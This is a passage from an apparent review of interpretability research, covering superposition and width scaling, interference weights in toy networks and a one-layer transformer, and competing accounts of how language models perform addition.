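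*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) avoided SAEs by treating each token as a feature. The matrix that turns the last residual stream vector into logits has one row per token, so those rows can serve as the feature directions. A model may have a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" sets out to explain why wider models have lower loss. It uses a version of the 2022 autoencoder in which some features are more frequent than others. Changing the weight decay moves the network between weak superposition, where it represents only the most frequent features, and strong superposition, where it represents all of them. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out, so how it falls with width depends on how the frequencies are distributed. Under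 strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between the features' vectors, and it falls roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, for a wide range of frequency distributions.

The reason is geometric. If *ν* vectors of length 1 share *m* dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be lower than

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

For the pentagon this is 3/8, or 0.375, which equals the average of 0.309² and 0.809², so the pentagon is as spread out as five vectors in a plane can be. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, the expression approaches 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the squared overlap. The error in the output depends on the squared overlaps, so it halves too.

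Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Three of their measurements are relevant to whether the toy model applies to real language models, but some could provide much stronger evidence than others.

The lengths of the rows are a fair test of weak against strong superposition. When superposition is weak, the toy network gives rare features rows near zero. None of the language models did this with rare tokens. Every token has a row of appreciable length, and since there are more tokens than dimensions, some rows must overlap. However, this result applies to output tokens, which are an unusual kind of feature. A model must be able to predict every token, but it need not represent a given abstract property of the text.

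The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, as predicted, though the data were noisy enough that Liu and colleagues didn't fit a line to them. Even a perfect fit would have revealed little about training because, as Guo and colleagues note, random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues also showed that the overlaps between well-represented features were usually more even than those between random vectors. The average overlap in the language models is equally compatible with this kind of arrangement and with no particular arrangement.

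The third measurement was of the loss itself, on four collections of text. Liu and colleagues fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

with a separate constant *L*<sub>0</sub> for each combination of model family and text collection, to absorb whatever doesn't depend on width. They found *α* = 0.91 ± 0.04. The toy model predicts about 1, and its own fitted exponents ranged from 0.89 to 1.01 depending on the feature frequencies. From published results on the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

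The exponent could have come out quite differently, so the match was a real test of the toy model's prediction. It is much less clear that the match supports the model's explanation. In these families, wider models are also deeper, and their extra layers reduce the loss too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the contribution of depth might shrink at a similar rate, which would leave the exponent near 1, but they didn't measure it separately. An earlier toy model also predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*, for an unrelated reason. In that model, many parameters do the same job with independent noise, and the noise averages out. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models with more capacity than their task needs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the matching exponents as a reason to test the mechanism itself, by checking whether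 interference predicts changes in loss when width or feature statistics change.

The 2025 toy model also seems to be missing something. To get strong superposition, Liu and colleagues had to replace weight decay with its opposite, a term that pulls every row towards length 1. Language models show strong superposition without such a term, and Liu and colleagues can only guess why. They expect ordinary weight decay to suppress superposition in language models, but the BOWS results suggest that it may not. A network with independent features can shrink its weights only by dropping some features or representing them more weakly. When features are correlated, it can also shrink its weights by letting related features share directions, and in BOWS weight decay encouraged this overlap.

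Guo and colleagues, a team that includes two of the three authors of the 2025 paper, have since found that strong superposition can arise in the toy model without that term if the network is wide enough. They used 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features got a direction and others got none, although all were statistically identical. As the width grew, the network represented more of them, until at a critical width it represented them all. If *E* is the average number of active features, the critical width grows as

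$$m^* \sim E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

Below it, most of the loss comes from missing features, and the loss falls slowly with width. Above it, the loss falls as 1/*m*. The formula reflects a trade-off between the interference from representing a feature and the loss from dropping it. Interference grows as more features are active and shrinks as the network widens, while the loss from dropping a feature doesn't depend on width.

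This gives a sharper prediction for language models than the 1/*m* law does, because the behaviour should change at a particular width. Guo and colleagues didn't test it on language models, but they cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stayed above a floor when the width was below a threshold of this form. Their study is closer to an experiment than comparing finished models from different families is. A full test would also vary how many features are active at once, since sparsity drives superposition in the 2022 model. None of the measurements on pretrained models described here did that.

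## Interference weights: from a toy network to a one-layer language model

A model that packs many features into few dimensions must also pack the connections between those features into the same space, which creates some useless connections, called interference weights. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic studied them in a toy network in 2025. The following year, Nicholas Turner, who was part of that team, and two other colleagues found them in a small transformer trained on text.

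An interference weight is a connection between interpretable units that exists because the units share a low-dimensional space, and it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn how a model behaves on every input by reading its weights like a program. A large weight between two features can be mere interference, so this kind of reading will produce many meaningless results. Largely for this reason, Anthropic's researchers had turned to "attribution graphs", which describe only how a model handles a single prompt.

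### How a narrow residual stream creates extra connections

Suppose that feature *i* writes a vector **d**<sub>i</sub> to the residual stream, and that unit *j* reads from the stream by taking the dot product with its own vector **r**<sub>j</sub>. The strength of the connection is

$$V_{ji} = \mathbf{r}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the model stores only the two vectors and never their product.

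For feature *i* to have no effect on unit *j*, their vectors must be orthogonal. In a 256-dimensional stream, **r**<sub>j</sub> can be orthogonal to at most 255 independent directions. If 4,096 features write to the stream, **r**<sub>j</sub> will usually overlap with thousands of features that are irrelevant to what the unit computes.

Most of these overlaps are small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets out a lower bound on the largest one. If 4,096 directions of length 1 share 256 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least 0.06. If the directions were random, some overlaps would be several times as large. A model can reduce the interference by using different vectors for reading and writing, but it can't remove all of it.

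The 2022 toy model of superposition already contains a simple case of interference weights. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the model can be seen as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, the five useful connections run from each feature to itself and have strength 1. The other twenty connections are interference, ten of strength 0.309 and ten of strength −0.809.

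### A toy network that imitates a sparser one

In the pentagon, the useful connections are larger than the rest, so sorting by size would find them. Olah and colleagues suspected that sorting would work less well in language models. In a 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues had found a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) whose connections that made sense overlapped in size with those that didn't.

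To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a larger one with known connections:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v})$$

*A* is a 128 × 128 matrix with eight blocks of 16 features each. Only about a tenth of the entries within the blocks are non-zero, which leaves roughly 200 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The imitating network must squeeze its input through 16 dimensions:

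$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{y}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Its virtual weights are the entries of *U* = *W*<sub>up</sub>*W*<sub>down</sub>. Every row of *U* is a combination of the same 16 rows of *W*<sub>down</sub>, so *U* can't match *A* exactly.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One is the difference between each observed weight and the weight the model would ideally have. The other, which most of the later work uses, is based on how much ablating the weight changes the loss. In the toy network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, but their effect on the loss distinguished them. In a simpler version, training with a second random seed produced similar real weights and unrelated interference weights. Measuring every weight's effect on the loss is impractical in a large model, so the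 team also tried substitutes that are easier to compute, such as a weight's average contribution to its target. These missed many real weights but were better at capturing the ones that mattered most.

The resemblance to Bricken and colleagues' model is weak evidence, because the team searched for settings that would produce it and couldn't make all of the patterns last until the end of training. They also called the work very preliminary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the network from the written description but could reliably reproduce its behaviour only after changing the setup to keep *W*<sub>down</sub> fixed during training.

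Arora and colleagues also objected to judging weights one at a time, because the effect of removing two weights together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. They instead trained a mask on the virtual weights. At each training step they picked a random number *k*, kept roughly the *k* highest-scoring weights, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss. The resulting ranking was much better than the 2025 substitutes at recovering the non-zero entries of *A*. Removing the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below that of the intact network, as expected if some of them were harmful.

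### The virtual weights of a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on English text and computer code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

Tokens and logits are already interpretable, but MLP neurons are often polysemantic, so the team trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to reproduce the MLP's output. They then multiplied the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, latents and logits. The model's 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs.

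| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Inputs to latents, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Latents to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Inputs to logits, copied by a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Inputs to latents, copied by a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs, setting a head's attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

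This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model exactly reproduces the original's output if one adds back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict. The team didn't score that remainder.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. Let **a** be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and **p** the model's probabilities for the next token. Effectiveness is then

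$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{a}^\top F \mathbf{a}\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix. The formula approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the outputs with and without the weight. It uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

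For a weight *w* that affects only the logit of token *j*, and whose source has activation *s*, this simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is very unlikely whenever its source is active. For example, if a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2, its score on that input is 0.08. If the token has a probability of 0.0001, the score is 0.00005.

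Helpfulness is the average change in loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For weights that act directly on a logit, the change on a single prediction has an exact formula:

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ is the correct token}]$$

In the earlier example, a weight adds 1 to a logit, giving the token a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight reduces the loss by 0.135 when the token is wrong and increases it by 0.865 when the token is right. The average loss therefore stays the same if the token is correct 13.5% of the time in such contexts. If the token is never correct, a weight that promotes it can only increase the loss.

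### "IN" and "utions"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". It combines the scores from three paths. Alone, the direct path would predict " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest combined score.

Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions". This continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has an effect. It probably remains because that effect is so small. Other contributions push "utions" down, and the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. The model also can't adjust the weight separately, since changing the vector for "IN" or for "utions" would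 alter thousands of other connections.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. The top entries are all upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

This is the clearest example in the study because both ends of the connection are tokens, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder. If one end were a latent, that latent might mix several features, and the strange connection might belong to one of them.

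### What the scores revealed

A weight's size was only a weak guide to its usefulness. One latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as one would expect. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect it to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves those tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

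A third latent responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but the attention heads supply nearly the opposite position signal. The two add up to roughly a constant, so position has little net effect on the latent. The most effective inputs are strong negative ones from whitespace tokens and a weak positive one from the line break itself. Attention detects the surrounding code, and the negative weights keep the latent from responding to other kinds of whitespace.

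To see whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, effectiveness didn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, since training works to reduce the loss, and correcting a harmful weight reduces it more when the weight has a large effect.

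The team then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among the tokens would give 8.32. By this measure, removing 85% of the weights erases about 1.4% of what the model has learned. Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. But when the team kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance fell badly.

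Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model sparse enough to understand. To estimate how sparse it could get, they measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. At that rate, the whole model would have over 150 million helpful weights, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate was still in the tens of millions when they counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero.

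This count probably overstates how many connections the model needs. Most of the measured effects are tiny and spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero. Accidental connections would probably look much the same, since some would happen to reduce the loss slightly. Prieto and colleagues showed in their word-based autoencoder that overlap between related features can improve predictions, so accidental connections can help in that way too. A weight that helps is not interference under the definition based on loss, but it might be under the definition based on ideal weights.

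The benefit is also very unevenly distributed. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.4% estimate rests on fewer than 200 weights, and even if it is right, it implies about 8 million such weights in the full model, nearly three times the original number of parameters.

### How far the toy network's lessons carried over

As in the toy network, harmful connections in the language model can be as large as useful ones, the effect on the loss can identify them, and scores that take less compute can find the most important useful weights. The toy results gave little indication of how many helpful weights would remain. By design, only about 1% of the toy network's possible connections were real, and its features were known in advance. Every non-zero entry of *A* was also chosen to be positive, so the circuit to be imitated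 had no inhibitory connections like those that control the line-break latent.

Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of helpful weights to the choice of units. For example, a model might use a single rule about which parts of speech can follow one another, which would become a huge number of helpful weights when written as connections between individual tokens. Some of the transcoder's latents are also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. The team therefore suspects that a better way of scoring the weights wouldn't make the model much sparser. They didn't try a learned mask, but Arora and colleagues' result in the toy network is a reason to check their suspicion with one, since it can account for how weights act together.

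The model is also unusually easy to expand because it has no normalisation, the step in which most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Normalisation makes the strength of a connection depend on everything else in the stream, so without it the model's virtual weights are constant. The model has only one MLP layer, so it has no connections from one transcoder latent to another, which are the main subject of circuit analysis in deeper models. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, and interference might look different in a fully trained model. In the toy network, further training gave the interference weights more structure.

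### Evidence from deeper models

The evidence from larger models is weaker because nobody has measured how removing individual virtual weights affects their loss. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. They sampled 1,000 latents and checked whether the two latents joined by each of their connections were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together in those tokens.

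If two latents are never active together, a positive connection between them probably never affects the model's behaviour. But the sample may have missed rare texts in which such a connection matters, and Ameisen and colleagues called the result only suggestive. Turner and colleagues later wrote that the result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but according to the 2025 appendix it came from the 18-layer model. The evidence from Haiku itself is less direct. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only latents active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense. This fits the idea that many confusing connections link latents that are never used together, but it doesn't show that those connections are useless.

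To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two ends are active together. If *a*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>j</sub> are the activations of the source and the target, the adjusted weight is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. In the 18-layer model, it made the connections of one latent, which promotes names of games, much easier to interpret. But it also gave high scores to some extremely small weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA's results depend on the dataset used to measure the activations. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero, however important the connection is.

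In the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gave similar scores to a modified version of these measures that handles inhibition better. This is some reason to trust the less compute-intensive measures in deeper models, which have too many pairs of latents to check them all. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, and so nearly 10<sup>15</sup> possible pairs. Olah and colleagues suggested measuring how a small sample of weights in a large model affects the loss, and comparing those effects with the scores from the less compute-intensive measures.

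## Addition: from a one-layer transformer to pretrained language models

Even a one-layer language model has too many virtual weights to read like a program. But *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) recovered something close to a program for how one small transformer, trained only on modular addition, gets its answers. Pretrained language models can also add, and four research groups have since proposed accounts of how they do it. These accounts agree more on how the models represent numbers than on how they add them.

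### Adding with angles

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Adding angles gives the same result. If each hour is 30°, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If *w* is the angle per unit (30° in the example), the coordinates of the sum follow from those of the two numbers:

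$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 9 the cosine and sine are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.866, which are the coordinates of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

In the example, this is 1 for the right answer, 0.866 for its neighbors 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock. Scoring is easy because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the output weights can store, but it is hard to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*.

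Nanda and colleagues' network added numbers modulo 113. It used five frequencies, *w* = 2π*k*/113 with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the number after it about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.6. With *k* = 1 alone, which divides one turn of the circle into 113 steps, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is nearly a tie.

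### How the team checked the algorithm

The network has one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised the training pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer nearly all the remaining pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the weights. If the network represents numbers as angles, the weights that embed the numbers 0 to 112 should consist of a few waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, and the remainder was under 0.55% of its size. A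 weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

The ablations supported this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions through which the MLP passes on its sines and cosines made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. Few claims about a neural network have this much support, although this network has just one task and one circuit.

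### Similar networks, different algorithms

A small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they held the attention constant regardless of the numbers. This network also arranged the numbers in circles, but it averaged the two points and worked with their midpoint, inside the circle. They call this the Pizza algorithm.

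On the clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, and so 2 again. But how far the midpoint is from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 5 the distance is 0.5. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is 0, and the midpoint contains no information about the sum. The Pizza score is therefore

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

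This only requires the network to take absolute values, which is easy with ReLUs, rather than multiply its inputs together. Using several circles at different frequencies helps because some circles work well on inputs that others handle poorly. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the second network's logits. The Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained 75%. So an account can explain most of what a network does and still describe the wrong algorithm. They told the two algorithms apart by finding predictions on which the algorithms differ, such as whether the right answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*.

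Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after division by several others. Periodic features are common regardless. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in a recurrent network, and *Assign and Add* (2026) reports them in a small transformer that must look up the values of variables before adding them.

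Changing the task makes a bigger difference. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. That model works on the digits of the answer in parallel, using different procedures for the first, middle and last digits. Anyone predicting how a language model adds would therefore have had two quite different toy models to choose from.

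### Fourier features in GPT-2-XL

Ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, doesn't wrap round. A model that worked only modulo 10 could compute the last digit of the answer but not its size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found separate signals for the last digit and the size in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They had first fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of held-out sums right.

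Given the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some of the model's layers raise the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raise those of every second or every tenth number. Described as waves over the numbers, these contributions have either very long periods or periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36°, so 15 would sit at 180° and 93 at 108°. These angles add up to 288°, the angle for 8, which is the last digit of 108. The long waves then only need to be accurate enough to distinguish 108 from 98 and 118.

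To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long or the short waves. Removing the long waves from the MLP layers' outputs lowered accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers' outputs lowered it to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing short waves from the MLPs or long waves from attention had little effect.

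This is good causal evidence about a model fine-tuned on addition. For two models without fine-tuning, GPT-J and Phi-2, Zhou and colleagues showed only that similar waves are present and that most errors are multiples of 10 (93% in GPT-J and 73% in Phi-2). One would expect such errors if the last digit were right and the estimate of size were wrong, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

The study also shows that the pretrained GPT-2-XL learned its periodic features from text. When trained from scratch on the same sums, GPT-2-XL developed no short waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings. By contrast, the 2023 network's task wrapped round, which suits a circular representation. Because 113 is prime, none of that network's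 five periods is a whole number (the longest is about 8.07), whereas periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit decimal notation.

### A helix, and perhaps a Clock

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three unmodified models use the Clock algorithm. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

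Their first claim is about representation. They propose that the vector for a number *a* is a linear function of nine quantities, namely *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A circle combined with a steady movement in one direction makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To test it, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix's value for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real vector. The nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect,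 so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the nine directions of greatest variation beat it. The vectors probably contain further structure that addition doesn't need.

The second claim is about the algorithm GPT-J uses. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert this into logits. In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, attention did most of the modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons as sums of waves. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones and ablated all other neurons, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance.

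However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step of the Clock algorithm, which turns two helices into a third. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities, and point out that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated this step in the toy network either. Without it, the evidence for the Clock is much weaker than the evidence for the helix. A model that represents every number as a helix will represent the sum as one too, however it found the sum. A memorised table of digit sums would have the same inputs and outputs. Testing a prediction on which the Clock and the table differ, like the one that separated the Clock from the Pizza, would give stronger evidence.

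Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that these models might combine the Clock with other methods. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, with a faithfulness of 0.96. That score shows that these components are enough to do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how they do it, because a circuit that contains whole MLP layers could be running almost any algorithm.

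They therefore looked at individual neurons, and found that 200 in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough for each operation. Many had simple activation patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number or a particular remainder. On "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and these effects add up. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic, although the match only had to exceed 60% and the team had chosen the types by inspection.

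If the account is right, disabling a heuristic should mainly hurt the sums to which it applies. Accuracy on those sums did fall by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, which was more than on other sums. Disabling neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a sum lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

The model's mistakes fit the account less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail where too few heuristics applied, but the sums it got wrong had *more* relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the failed sums, which gives the account modest support.

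### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and ends in a latent for sums near 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Zhou and colleagues found the same division between size and last digit in GPT-2-XL using a different method.

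But the central step on the last-digit path looks like an entry in a memorised addition table rather than a rotation. Anthropic's researchers found that the latent for "6 + 9" also fires outside explicit sums. In one text, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can get by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. Replacing the latent with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if each latent acts as a table entry.

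The method may favour this kind of finding. A transcoder is trained to use only a few latents at a time, so it could split a smooth rotation into many separate cases that each look like an entry in a table.

### Which parts carried over

The four accounts rest on different interventions, and their results aren't on a common scale:

| Account | Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Filter waves out of all attention and MLP outputs | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 6% without long waves and 27% without short ones |
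| Helix and Clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | Replace a number's vector with the fitted helix | 86% of the effect of the real vector |
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Disable one type of heuristic | Accuracy falls by 29 points from 95% where the heuristic applies |
| Size and last-digit paths (*Circuit Tracing*) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap one last-digit latent for another | The last digit changes as predicted |

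These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. If a neuron fires for even numbers, its activation is a wave with a period of 2. If it fires for results between 150 and 180, its activation is a bump that can be built from longer waves. Since two of the teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, they probably described many of the same neurons in different words. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a larger mechanism.

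The main disagreement is whether a single rule covers every pair of numbers. The Clock performs the same calculation for 6 + 9 as for 7 + 8, while a table stores each sum separately and could lose one but keep the other. One could test this by disabling the neurons that matter most for one pair of digits and checking whether accuracy drops equally on the other pairs.

The pretrained models therefore represent numbers periodically, as the 2023 network does, but with different periods and an added component for size. The evidence doesn't establish that they also use the same algorithm. Something like the Clock may produce the last digit in some models, but a lookup table fits the same results about as well, and the rough estimate of size has no counterpart in modular addition.

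All three studies of open models used numbers that the model's tokenizer encodes as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B tokenizes each digit separately, so it must also combine the digits somehow. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B also splits most two- and three-digit numbers into multiple tokens. The toy transformer that works digit by digit might be the better guide to models like these.

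Modular addition would be most useful to a language model on problems that wrap around, such as finding the month five months after September. A model that worked like the 2023 network would rotate around a circle of twelve months to reach February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama instead uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If other models do the same, language models don't use the toy model's algorithm even on the kind of problem it was found on, and the circular representations of months that researchers have seen in them are poor evidence of how they count months.

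## In-context learning as gradient descent: from regression tasks to language models

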